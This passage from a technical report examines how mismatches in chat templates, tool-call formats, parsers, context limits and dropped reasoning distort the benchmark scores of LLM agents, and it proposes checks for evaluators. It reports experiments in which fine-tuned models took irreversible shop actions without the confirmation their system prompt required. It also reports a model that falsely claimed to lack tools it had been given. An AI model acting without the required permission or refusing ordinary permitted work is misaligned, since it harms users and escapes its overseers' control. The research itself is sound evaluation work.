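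|---|---|---|
| Request for a program | Text observation from the user | User message |
| Explanation with a block of Python | Code action with a description | Explanation and a call to `execute_ipython_cell` |
| User message containing the program's output | Text observation from the environment | Output with a label naming the tool |
| No equivalent tool | Message action marked as the end | Call to `finish` |

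The original chat contained no tool calls. The converted version uses OpenHands' call syntax, observation layout and way of ending a run, so it removes several differences that can make a fine-tuned model fail.

Automated checks then verify the format of tool calls, look for a proper ending, and require that at least 80% of the calls in a dataset come with an explanation in English. The scripts for the 13 datasets took 4,892 lines of code, while a script for a new scaffold averages about 77 lines. An evaluator can therefore reuse the converted datasets and write only the script for the test scaffold.

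Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on the converted runs, separately for each scaffold. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved.

| Model size | SWE-agent before | SWE-agent after | OpenHands before | OpenHands after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.4 | 20.2 | 2.8 | 20.4 |
| 14B | 2.0 | 34.4 | 5.8 | 30.6 |
| 32B | 2.2 | 40.3 | 10.6 | 36.8 |

Their abstract gives the average gain as about 20%. This must mean percentage points, because the 13 gains in their main results average 19.6 points. In relative terms, a rise from 0.4 to 20.2 is a fifty-fold increase.

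Because the starting scores are so low, some of the gain may come from learning to operate the scaffold rather than from greater skill. The experiments don't separate the two, because no model was trained on the same runs in unconverted form. They also don't show that conversion makes a model independent of its scaffold, since each model was tested in the same scaffold it was trained in.

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) measured how much format affected another model's score. Phi-4-mini scored 0 on the part of BFCL with prompts written by the benchmark's developers, because the official parser found no call in any of its answers. Many of these answers contained a call written as Python code or as JSON without the required tags. With a more lenient parser that could read these forms, the model scored 24.7. After fine-tuning, it scored 74.5 with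 the official parser.

About a third of the gain therefore came from format alone. The rest came from answering with calls instead of prose and from making several calls where a prompt needed several. On the user-contributed prompts, the lenient parser raised the starting score from 0 to 39.2. The score after fine-tuning was 63.8, so format accounts for about 60% of the gain there. Someone who used only the official parser would have greatly overestimated what the fine-tuning taught the model.

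### What conversion leaves out

A conversion script can rewrite an action, but it can't determine what the environment would have returned for the new version. If a recorded agent opened the SymPy file with a viewer that shows 100 lines, the script might replace the call with `cat sympy/core/sympify.py`. That command prints the whole file in a real run, but the converted run still shows 100 lines. Fine-tuning then trains the model to associate the command with output that the test scaffold never produces. Running the new commands in the original project would correct this, but that requires the project's environment, not only the recorded text.

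Habits that depend on a tool the target harness lacks are harder to convert. If a run recorded in Claude Code uses a planning tool, a script that converts the run to mini-swe-agent's format can delete the planning calls or turn them into ordinary text. The later actions still follow from the plan, so if the script deletes it, the model learns to make edits without the reasoning that led to them.

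Some of the datasets lacked reasoning even before conversion. Only 42% of the calls in SWE-Gym, a software-engineering dataset, have an explanation, and none do in Mind2Web, a collection of human browsing sessions. Both are below the quality check's 80% threshold.

Song and colleagues also didn't rely on conversion when the tools were very different. For the coding scaffolds, they left out Mind2Web and three other web datasets because browsing habits might interfere with command-line work. For AgentLab, they used only the web datasets. The training sets therefore contained about 30,000 samples for the coding scaffolds and 20,000 for AgentLab, a small part of the 1.3 million runs.

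One comparison in their results is weak evidence that conversion may lower scores. A 7B coding model fine-tuned on SWE-smith, a collection of runs recorded in SWE-agent, scored 15.2% in that scaffold. A general 7B model fine-tuned on the same collection after conversion to OpenHands scored only 1.0%. However, the starting models differ, and Qwen3-8B reached 11.0% with the converted runs, so the low score may have little to do with conversion.

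Qwen3-8B scored higher still, at 16.6%, when it trained on the mixture of converted datasets. Both training sets were in OpenHands' format, and the researchers repeated the SWE-smith runs until each set had about 30,000 samples, so neither the format nor the amount of data can explain the difference. Variety in tasks and ways of working appears to help even when the templates stay the same.

Fine-tuning on data in the right format can still lower a model's score. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 7.3% in OpenHands before fine-tuning. Training it on a single converted dataset, AgentInstruct, lowered the score to 0.6%, while training it on the mixture raised it to 9.1%. All three tests used the same scaffold, so the drop probably comes from the dataset's content.

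Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on filtered runs can work poorly. They trained a separate specialist model for each task, recorded its runs, and kept those that reached a correct result, used well-formed tool calls and followed the required interaction protocol. They then fine-tuned the starting model on runs from all the specialists. The resulting model scored 48.2 on the search benchmark, close to the search specialist's 49.9, but only 5.9 in the online shop, where the specialist scored 33.2. A more even mixture of tasks raised the shop score only to 10.1.

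The specialist was trained from the same starting model, by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, so the imitation result by itself doesn't show that this model can't handle the shop. Filtering for correct calls removed one possible cause of failure, but training on the demonstrations alone still wasn't enough.

### Recording new runs in the test scaffold

Recording runs in the test scaffold avoids conversion, and every observation is the real result of the action before it. It also uses the most resources, since a model has to attempt each task and the filter discards the failures. Thangarajah and colleagues collected the 576 successful Claude Code runs described earlier this way. GLM-4.7 produced these runs in two phases, first exploring the project and writing a plan, then making the repair.

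The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on both phases and tested it on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code and two other scaffolds. They ran each test with and without a separate turn in which the model wrote its own plan. The gains reported here are differences between the two models under the same planning condition.

| Scaffold | Planning turn | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
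| Claude Code | No | 42.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 48.2 | 55.8 | 7.6 |
| mini-swe-agent | No | 35.4 | 39.2 | 3.8 |
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 37.2 | 42.4 | 5.2 |
| OpenCode | No | 46.0 | 47.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenCode | Yes | 47.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 |

An evaluator who tested this model only in OpenCode without a planning turn would see fine-tuning add just 8 resolved tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. The evaluator might reasonably conclude that the demonstrations were poor, or that a model of this size can't get much beyond 47%. The OpenCode result would be misleading for a risk assessment, because in Claude Code the same weights resolved 50 more tasks than the starting model.

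Some of the 10-point gain in Claude Code may come from the model getting used to the scaffold. The starting model scored 3.2 points lower there than in OpenCode, perhaps because Claude Code was unfamiliar, and closing that gap would account for 3.2 of the 10 points. But the fine-tuned model scored 5.2 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenCode, so it must also have learned something that worked much better in the scaffold it was trained in.

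Some of the improvement transferred, especially to mini-swe-agent, but most of it stayed in Claude Code. This supports a weaker claim than that of Thangarajah and colleagues, who emphasise that all the gains are positive and conclude that the model learned a transferable planning skill. Their headline gains of 13.0, 7.0 and 3.4 points also include the help that the starting model gets from planning even without fine-tuning, because they compare a fine-tuned model that writes a plan with a starting model that doesn't.

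The model kept its performance in a newer release of Claude Code that changed the tool schemas and turn management. It scored 54.6 without a planning turn and 57.2 with one. This suggests that it tolerates modest changes to its training scaffold. The researchers did not test the starting model in that release, so the size of the gain there is unknown.

Thangarajah and colleagues also trained a version on the planning phases alone. Its fine-tuning data contained no repairs, yet it scored 53.8 in Claude Code without a planning turn, slightly more than the model trained on complete runs. They take this as direct evidence that it had learned Claude Code's planning conventions. But the 576 planning phases produced 14,162 training samples, or about 25 per run, far more than writing a plan requires. Most of these samples probably show the agent searching and reading the project with Claude Code's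 tools, and the model could have learned the tools' names, call format and observation layout from them.

GLM-4.7 is also stronger than the model trained on its runs, so its demonstrations may have taught general skill at finding faults. Training on execution phases alone, or on runs with deliberately poor plans, would help separate these explanations, but the researchers leave both experiments to future work. They also argue that which scaffold records the runs matters at least as much as the number of runs, since larger collections contain thousands. Testing this would require training a second model on 576 OpenHands runs of the same issues.

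### Demonstrations that always contain a call

Another regularity in collections of successful agent runs is that they rarely show a case where the right response is to call no tools, because solving the task nearly always requires them. Matching the scaffold does not change this. Kovalenko and Redchych studied the consequences by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 synthetic runs of an office assistant, which reads mail and manages a calendar, and about 15,000 runs from public tool-use datasets.

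Their first mixture had the opposite problem. Hundreds of the public runs contained stock refusals, in which the assistant claimed not to have a suitable tool. The fine-tuned model completed 99.4% of the office tasks, but its score on the main part of BFCL fell from 88.0 to 31.4. On 374 of 400 simple prompts it made no call, and in most cases it said it lacked access to the tool it had just been given. The office test did not reveal this because its tasks either clearly needed a tool or had nothing to do with the available tools.

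Kovalenko and Redchych removed the runs with stock refusals and limited the number that opened without a tool call, which restored the score to 84.8. But the filter also removed the examples of justified refusal, and all 14,999 remaining public runs contained a call. BFCL includes 240 prompts for which none of the tools fit. The starting model declined to make a call on 213 of them, and the fine-tuned model on 180. The drop was much larger for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which declined on 81.2% of these prompts before fine-tuning and 35.4% after.

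A typical error was choosing the tool closest in topic. When a prompt asked for an external rate of return, the model called a function that calculates the internal rate. Such a call can be well-formed, so the valid-call rate doesn't reveal the error, and changing the template or parser wouldn't correct it.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing behaviour. In one version, they removed the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks, so that the model had to explain what it lacked. It still declined 180 of the 240 prompts. Another version included 1,500 examples with tools that were related to the request but couldn't fulfil it. BFCL tests this situation, and the model now declined 215 prompts, slightly more than before any fine-tuning.

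Despite the improvement, the repaired versions did worse at asking for confirmation in a simulated online shop whose tools the model had never seen. The system prompt told the model to ask before any irreversible action, such as placing an order or issuing a refund. Over 547 tasks, the starting model took 7 such actions without asking. The first repaired version took 24, and the version with the 1,500 extra examples took 64. Its success rate on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. The researchers suspect that practice in deciding whether a tool fits had replaced the step of asking for permission.

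The model had apparently learned to associate confirming with the names of the office tools. To weaken this association, Kovalenko and Redchych renamed the tools in a third of the office runs and added notes about each tool's effects to its description. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, a difference too small to be reliable. They suspect that changing the names in a third of the runs added too little variety.

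These models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only small sets of added weights, so larger models may keep more of their earlier behaviour. But at this size, a change to the data that fixes failures on one test can cause failures on another. An evaluator who adjusts the training data to suit a harness would have to repeat the earlier tests, including some with tools that never appeared in the data.

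## Reports from released models: templates, parsers, context limits and dropped reasoning

Unlike Kovalenko and Redchych, someone who downloads a released model can't change its training data when a test goes wrong, and often doesn't know which formats its developers used in training. Several developers and users have published accounts of released models that failed in unfamiliar software, usually with a diagnosis and sometimes with scores from before and after a fix. Most of these models are much larger than the ones in the controlled experiments, but nobody planned these cases as experiments, so the causes are harder to separate.

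### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model that Moonshot AI also sells through an API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the API's tool calling on a vLLM server. The test has about 4,000 requests, and roughly a third of them lead to a tool call on Moonshot's API. On vLLM, the model usually answered the requests in that third in plain text.

| Set-up | Attempted calls | Valid calls | Valid-call rate |
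|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 1,286 | 1,286 | 100% |
| vLLM before the fixes | 248 | 218 | 88% |
| vLLM after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% |

The valid-call rate is misleading here, and the number of attempted calls was the better warning sign. The rate was 88% when the set-up was badly broken, because the model rarely attempted a call, and it fell to 76% after repairs that more than quadrupled the number of valid calls.

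To find the main fault, the engineer applied the chat template outside vLLM and sent the resulting prompt to an endpoint that doesn't apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM used the template. Kimi K2's template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn only if the server passes a certain setting. For security reasons, vLLM passes only settings that the template function explicitly declares. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM silently dropped it. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as ordinary text.

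The second fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. When an assistant message contained only a call, its text field was empty, and vLLM converted that field to a list containing one empty text item. Kimi's template expected a string, so it printed the list into the prompt as code, putting `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` in front of the model's earlier call.

The third problem was in vLLM's parser. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`. If the conversation history came from another system and contained shorter identifiers such as `search:0`, the model sometimes copied that format and wrote `search:2`. The parser tried to split this at the full stop, found none, and discarded an otherwise correct call. Moonshot's API prevents the problem by renaming old identifiers before they reach the model.

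Moonshot corrected the template and its settings, which fixed the first two faults. For the third, it advised users to rename identifiers the way its API does, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser. The published counts compare only the original set-up with the final one, so they don't show how much each repair contributed. However, the engineer considered the missing marker the primary cause. The post gives the final number of valid calls as 1,007 in a table and 971 in the text, each about three quarters of the API's total.

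Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. On Moonshot's API, a component called the Enforcer prevents these calls by restricting the model's output to the tools on offer, so the API's perfect record reflects both the model and the Enforcer. Anyone with the weights could build a similar component, so a risk assessment should not count all 318 invalid calls on vLLM as errors an outsider couldn't prevent.

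### Different providers and a special format

Other companies that served Kimi K2 had similar trouble. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the model's performance as inconsistent across providers and presents an open-source tool for checking providers, which the vLLM engineer also used. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool sends a provider the official set of prompts, then compares how each response ends and the content of any tool call with the official API's results.

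Differences between providers can also come from sampling settings, which control how randomly the server picks each token, rather than from format mismatches. When users reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, a later version of the model, Moonshot traced many of them to the wrong sampling settings. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company responded by enforcing fixed settings in its API and checking that users send the model's reasoning back to it. It then found widespread differences among providers that these measures did not address. Moonshot worried that users could not tell "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations", and evaluators face the same problem.

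OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are especially sensitive to the serving software because they use an unusual format called harmony. OpenAI trained them on this format, which structures conversations, reasoning and function calls, and warns that they will not work correctly without it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the models can call tools in the middle of their reasoning, so a server that mishandles the reasoning may also lose tool calls.

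A mismatched field name can also drop the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* asks providers to return the reasoning and let developers send it back, but says there is no general agreement on whether to call the field `reasoning` or `reasoning_content`. If the server uses one name and the scaffold looks for the other, the next prompt will lack the reasoning and nothing will report an error.

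Using the official files may not prevent every mismatch either. A user's post on Hugging Face, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, reports differences between the template released with gpt-oss-120b and the published description of harmony, mostly around tool calls. Simon Willison argues on his weblog that tool calling is particularly vulnerable to differences between providers, because models learn specific conventions and the effects of small mistakes in them are hard to diagnose. These accounts make it plausible that mismatches reduce gpt-oss's performance, but they are weaker evidence than the counts for Kimi K2, where the same requests succeeded or failed depending on the software.

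### Ten models and five tool-call formats

Released models were uneven at following exact tool-call formats in the Qwen Team's test, whose averages appear earlier in this report. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model wrote a tool call exactly as the system prompt required, for each of five coding environments.

| Model | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Format 5 |
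|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.0 | 14.0 | 41.8 | 29.8 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.4 | 57.0 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 91.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 82.9 | 24.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.0 | 64.0 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 68.3 | 48.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 57.4 | 81.0 |
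| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5 | 70.0 | 91.8 | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 98.0 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 93.0 |

GLM-4.7 never followed the fifth format, but the format isn't especially hard, since every model from another developer scored at least 77 on it. GLM-4.7 did worse than its predecessor in two formats and better in two others, so upgrading a model can break a harness that used to work.

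A score of exactly zero suggests that the model repeated the same formatting error, such as a wrong tag name, because a model that had only partly learned the format would probably get it right sometimes. If so, adding a few lines to the parser might recover most of the calls. The table alone can't confirm this, and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* doesn't mention any such fix.

These differences don't carry over directly to task success. The Qwen Team also ran several of the models on SWE-bench Verified in three scaffolds.

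| Model | SWE-agent | mini-swe-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 72.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2 | 70.8 | – |

No model's scores differ by more than 8 points across the three scaffolds, compared with 28 to 44 points for the smaller fine-tuned models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested. The developers of these large models may have trained them on many scaffolds, including these three. A real run also allows retries, while the format test counts each wrong call as a failure. The dash for Kimi-K2.5 in OpenHands means the Qwen Team couldn't get reliable results, so the table may understate the problem. If researchers leave out results when the mismatch is bad enough, the published scores will look more consistent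 than the models are.

MiniMax noticed a mismatch in its own M2 model before release. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) says the company first tried to make M2 a general agent by training it with more and more tools. Benchmark scores rose to respectable levels, but performance collapsed when researchers switched to a different scaffold. They then varied everything that can change during a run: the tools and their descriptions, the system prompt, the user's request, the environment and the tool results.

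*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that, for some kinds of office and research work, the company recorded demonstrations from several strong models in deliberately altered scaffolds. For application development, it recorded runs with a long system prompt full of expert advice, then deleted parts of that prompt before training so that the model would learn to follow the advice without reading it. This deliberate mismatch between the recording and training prompts makes sense because the developers expected the model to work without the long prompt later.

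MiniMax says that M2 then did better than expected in obscure scaffolds, but gives no scores for this. M2's successor, M2.1, scored from 48.0 to 93.8 across the five formats in the Qwen Team's test. Varied training may have helped a great deal, but the model's scores still depended on format.

### Invented fields in Claude's edit calls

Like GLM-4.7, some newer Claude models handle a format worse than their predecessors did. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes the problem in Pi, a third-party coding scaffold. Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with the fields `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add a field that doesn't exist, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`, which older Claude models didn't do. Pi then rejects the call and asks for another attempt.

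In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the model got the old and new text exactly right but made an error unrelated to the edit.

The errors also depended on the earlier conversation. Ronacher never saw them when he asked for an edit in a fresh session, only when he continued another user's recorded sessions, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. In those sessions, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Deleting its earlier reasoning halved the failure rate, and turning on Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to stop the model from producing fields outside the schema, eliminated the failures. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of failing, an edit would take 1.25 attempts on average, a moderate overhead if the scaffold allows retries.

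Ronacher's hypothesis is that Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool takes a single replacement and one optional setting, `replace_all`, and its client software repairs many mistakes by accepting alternative parameter names, converting types and removing unknown fields. In reinforcement learning with such a scaffold, a run with slightly malformed calls can still succeed, so training does little to discourage them. The model may also have learned that an edit can have one extra setting. Since Pi's schema has no name for that setting, the model would make one up each time, which would account for the variety of invented fields.

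This fits the facts Ronacher reports, but he inferred the training set-up from Claude Code's minified client code, since Anthropic has not disclosed it. Other developers counteract the problem he describes. MiniMax penalises tool-call format errors during reinforcement learning, and the Qwen Team lowers the reward for the tokens in an invalid call. If Anthropic does the same, a client that tolerates malformed calls would explain less of the problem.

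Pi's nested list could also be part of the cause. Ronacher thinks the model has to write the list as JSON, with long passages of code in quoted strings, and then decide after each passage whether the entry is complete. The invented fields appear at exactly this point. Writing such a list might be difficult in any scaffold, but that wouldn't explain why the older models managed it. Continuing the same sessions with a flat edit tool that has unfamiliar parameter names would help separate the two causes. If the invented fields disappeared, the nesting would be the more likely cause.

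### Runs that outgrow the context

Context limits can cause a different kind of failure, in which the server rejects a request before the model writes anything. When Thangarajah and colleagues tested SERA-32B and Nex-N1 in Claude Code, requests to both models failed for this reason until the researchers extended the context. SERA-32B then resolved a third of the tasks and Nex-N1 half, so counting the rejected requests as failed tasks would have considerably understated the models' ability.

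Extending the context lets a run continue, but it also takes the model beyond the lengths it saw in training. SERA scored almost 5 points higher when its developers doubled the test limit to about twice its training length, which shows that a model can still be useful at lengths it didn't see in training.

The score could have risen even if SERA works less well at 50,000 tokens than at 20,000, because a run that needs 40,000 tokens can rarely succeed under the lower limit but sometimes can under the higher one. Measuring the decline would require comparing how often the model acts correctly early and late in tasks of similar difficulty.

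A limit on training length also changes which demonstrations remain. Jimenez and colleagues discarded almost half of their examples because of such a limit. In agent data, the long runs probably include many of the harder tasks and many cases in which the agent noticed a mistake and recovered. A dataset without them over-represents tasks that go smoothly. A model fine-tuned on it might give up early or fail to recover from an error, even if the test server allowed ample context. Evaluators can check for this bias by comparing the tasks they discarded with the ones they kept.

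Large developers instead train on longer sequences. The Qwen Team raised the training length from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens, partly so the model could learn how files in a repository depend on each other. MiniMax's reinforcement learning includes runs of up to 192,000 tokens, and the limit rises in stages so the model learns short tasks first.

Test runs can exceed a model's context limit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens, which more than 20% of test cases exceeded on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. With the same weights, the model scored 51.4 without context management and 67.6 when the scaffold managed the context so that the search could continue.

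The model's behavior is also part of the cause, though. DeepSeek's developers observed that their model often checks its own work redundantly, and that this pushed runs over the context limit in MCP-Mark, a benchmark of tool use. A more concise agent could have finished within the same limit. A run that hits the limit can therefore reflect both a restrictive harness and redundant checking, and a larger context would make room for the checking without reducing it.

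Developers handle the overflow differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. When MiniMax tested M2.7 on BrowseComp, it removed all of the model's previous replies and all tool results whenever a run had used 30% of the maximum context. M2.7 scored 77.8 with this rule, and another lab testing the same weights without it could easily get a lower score.

### Reasoning deleted between tool calls

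MiniMax's rule is surprising because the company had earlier urged users never to delete the model's reasoning. M2 reasons before each tool call, and MiniMax trained it on runs in which all previous reasoning stayed in the context. MiniMax (2025) reports finding, soon after the release, that many applications were deleting this reasoning. The widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send reasoning back to the model. Anthropic's interface did, but many applications that used it still left the reasoning out. Losing the reasoning weakened M2's planning and self-correction, especially in long tasks.

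As a fix, MiniMax's API now returns the reasoning in a separate field that applications can include in the next request. The company also measured how much worse the model performs without the reasoning.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
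| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The largest loss was on τ²-Bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telephone company. An evaluator who saw M2 score 64 there might have judged it a mediocre service agent without realizing that the harness was dropping part of what the model had written.

The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports only 76.9 for M2 on τ²-Bench, averaged over the three domains, so two teams' scores for the same model differ by 10 points. MiniMax's own accounts also differ on which tasks gain most from keeping the reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists software engineering among the tasks with particularly large gains, without giving figures, but the 2025 numbers show the smallest difference there. The later statement may concern a newer model.

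Deleting reasoning both gives the model an unfamiliar kind of history, which is a format mismatch, and removes information that any model might need. MiniMax's figures can't separate these effects. A suitable control would be a version of M2 trained on histories without reasoning. It might have learned to put important conclusions in its visible messages, where they wouldn't be deleted.

A scaffold can accidentally trigger the deletion of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning. The model's template keeps the reasoning as long as only tool results arrive, and deletes it when the user sends a new message. The developers chose this rule because deleting the reasoning after every tool call forced the model to think through the whole problem again each time. But some scaffolds, including Terminus and the coding tool Roo Code, return tool results as user messages, so the template deletes the reasoning at every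 step.

DeepSeek advises users of such scaffolds to turn reasoning mode off. Its main Terminal-Bench 2.0 score, 46.4, came from Claude Code with reasoning on, and it scored 39.3 in Terminus with reasoning off. Both the scaffold and the mode differed between these runs, so the 7-point gap does not measure the mismatch. Measuring it would require two Terminus runs with reasoning on, one with Terminus unchanged and one with it modified to return results as tool messages.

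On SWE-bench Verified, the same model scored 73.1 in the main test and between 72 and 74 in several other settings, including Roo Code and the mode without reasoning. MiniMax lost 2.2 points on this benchmark. Together, these results suggest that deleting reasoning does little harm in code repair.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, found that deleting reasoning can improve scores. They ran a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 80 long tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. After every step, they deleted the model's reasoning but kept its actions and the results. The average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8, and token use fell by 63%.

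Almost two thirds of that gain came from the 20 security tasks, where the score rose from 44.2 to 67.4. The coding score stayed at about 69. Results for 20 tasks are also noisy. Deleting a random 10% of the reasoning lowered the coding score by 14 points, while deleting 20% lowered it by only 2. The researchers also tested a milder method on a larger set of 260 tasks, deleting the 80% of reasoning passages that are easiest to predict. The average rose by only 1.9 points, and scores fell in every field except security. So the evidence that deletion helps is good for security tasks and weak elsewhere.

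A second experiment suggests when reasoning is safe to delete. Wang and colleagues continued runs from fixed points with different parts of the reasoning removed. The score was 0.872 whether they kept the full history or only the latest reasoning, but fell to 0.675 when they deleted all the reasoning. At a point where the model had already written the relevant code to a file, clearing the later reasoning made no difference. They conclude that reasoning matters as long as it is the agent's only record of a conclusion.

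Deleting earlier reasoning may do more harm when the information in it isn't recorded anywhere else. An agent that repairs code leaves much of its progress in the files, where it can read it again. In a web search, the list of candidates the agent has ruled out may exist only in its reasoning. This would explain the pattern in MiniMax's figures, and why two Qwen3 models lost a few points on multi-turn function calling when Liu, Qian and colleagues removed earlier reasoning. The explanation is tentative, because these models differ in how their developers trained them to use past reasoning.

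In Ronacher's case, however, deleting reasoning halved the number of malformed edit calls. The same change could make more of a model's calls valid while worsening its choice of which calls to make, so an evaluator who tracks only one of these would misjudge the effect.

### How far the published cases can be trusted

People usually publish a failure after they have found its cause. If nobody finds the cause, the result looks like an ordinary low score and probably goes unreported, or is recorded as a weakness of the model. We therefore can't tell from the published cases what share of low scores comes from a format mismatch. People are also more likely to report a fault with a definite fix, such as a missing marker, than a gradual loss of good judgement in an unfamiliar scaffold, which has no obvious fix.

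Many of these reports also come from companies with a commercial interest in the findings. Moonshot and MiniMax publish evidence that their models work badly elsewhere, and MiniMax strongly recommends its own API. Fireworks AI, which hosts gpt-oss for paying customers, advertises that its own fixes improved tool calling. The Qwen Team designed the format test in which its model came second of ten. These interests affect how much weight the findings deserve without independent confirmation, though they don't make the findings false. The Kimi K2 case is among the easiest to check, because the engineer names the server and model versions, the weights are public, and anyone can repeat the requests. Outsiders can't repeat the Qwen Team's test in the same way because its environments are unnamed.

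Small differences need more caution than large ones. As Willison points out, models aren't fully deterministic even at temperature zero, so two runs of the same set-up can give different scores. A rise from 218 valid calls to about 1,000 is far too large to be chance, but a 2-point change after deleting reasoning could disappear in a second run.

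## Checks to run before the score is interpreted

The vLLM engineer could find the faults in Kimi K2's set-up because Moonshot's API gave a good result to compare with. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model has no official server for comparison, but does have the demonstrations, which are successful runs in a known format. The first three checks below use the demonstrations as the reference. The checks are ordered roughly from least to most work.

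| Check | What it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare token IDs | One demonstration and a few live requests | Engineers' debugging practice |
| 2. Replay demonstrations | The test environments, but no model | Inference from the mechanisms |
| 3. Compare losses | The weights and held-out demonstrations | Inference from the mechanisms |
| 4. Run a pilot and read the logs | A few dozen runs | Published evaluation guidance |
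| 5. Test both models in both scaffolds | Hundreds or thousands of runs | Research design, partly in guidance |
| 6. Repair the mismatch and test again | New code or more training, then more runs | Partly in guidance |

Checks 2 and 3 follow from how training and scaffolds work, and it is unclear what share of real mismatches they would find.

### Compare the tokens

The evaluator starts the harness on a task that also appears in the demonstrations, records the token IDs that reach the model, and compares them with the token IDs from the training code for the same task. If the formats match, the two sequences are identical up to the model's first output. If they don't, decoding a few tokens around the first difference usually shows the cause. A difference in the system message points to the scaffold's instructions, a difference in the tool list points to the schema or the template, and a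 difference at the very end points to a missing assistant-start marker.

The evaluator has to capture a real request instead of reconstructing it from the settings. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's instructions can come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider, which makes it hard to work out afterwards what the agent saw.

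The first request contains no history, so checking it won't reveal faults that begin with a tool call, such as Qwen3's disappearing reasoning block or the stray list in Kimi K2's prompts. The evaluator should therefore feed recorded steps into the harness and compare again after the first tool result. A third comparison, late in a long run, shows whether the scaffold has started to delete or summarise old turns.

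Hugging Face has a twelve-line test that checks whether a chat template rewrites earlier turns. It renders a dummy conversation with and without a tool result, and passes if the longer token sequence begins with the shorter one. The test takes milliseconds, but it does not check whether the training code and the harness use the same template.

If the IDs differ but decode to the same text, the cause is usually token drift, which is probably harmless at test time. But a duplicated beginning-of-sequence token can look similar, and is worth fixing. vLLM's engineer says checking the final token IDs is the only way to be certain about the subtlest faults, but found all three of Kimi K2's faults by looking at text. So comparing the text is a good start when a server doesn't return tokens.

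When the demonstrations come from another scaffold, their sequences will differ from the harness's almost everywhere, and the comparison can't show which differences matter. It also covers only what the model reads, so a harness with the right prompt but the wrong parser will pass.

### Replay the demonstrations

To test whether the harness handles model outputs correctly, the evaluator replaces the model with a small program that returns the recorded outputs of a successful run in order. The harness parses each output, executes the call and scores the result as usual. The harness passes if its parser extracts the same tool names and arguments that the original scaffold executed, and the tasks still succeed.

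A few dozen demonstrations are enough if they cover every tool and every way of ending a run. Edit calls are more informative than view calls because their arguments contain line breaks and quotation marks. Some replays will fail for harmless reasons, such as a temporary file with a new name or a package that is no longer available. The evaluator can identify these failures by first replaying the same runs in their original scaffold, and then leave them out.

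Replay also produces new observations, which the evaluator can compare with the recorded ones. This comparison will show added line numbers, a missing exit code or a shorter output limit, even if every call parses. It will also show calls that worked only because the recording scaffold repaired them, as may have happened in SWE-Lego's demonstrations.

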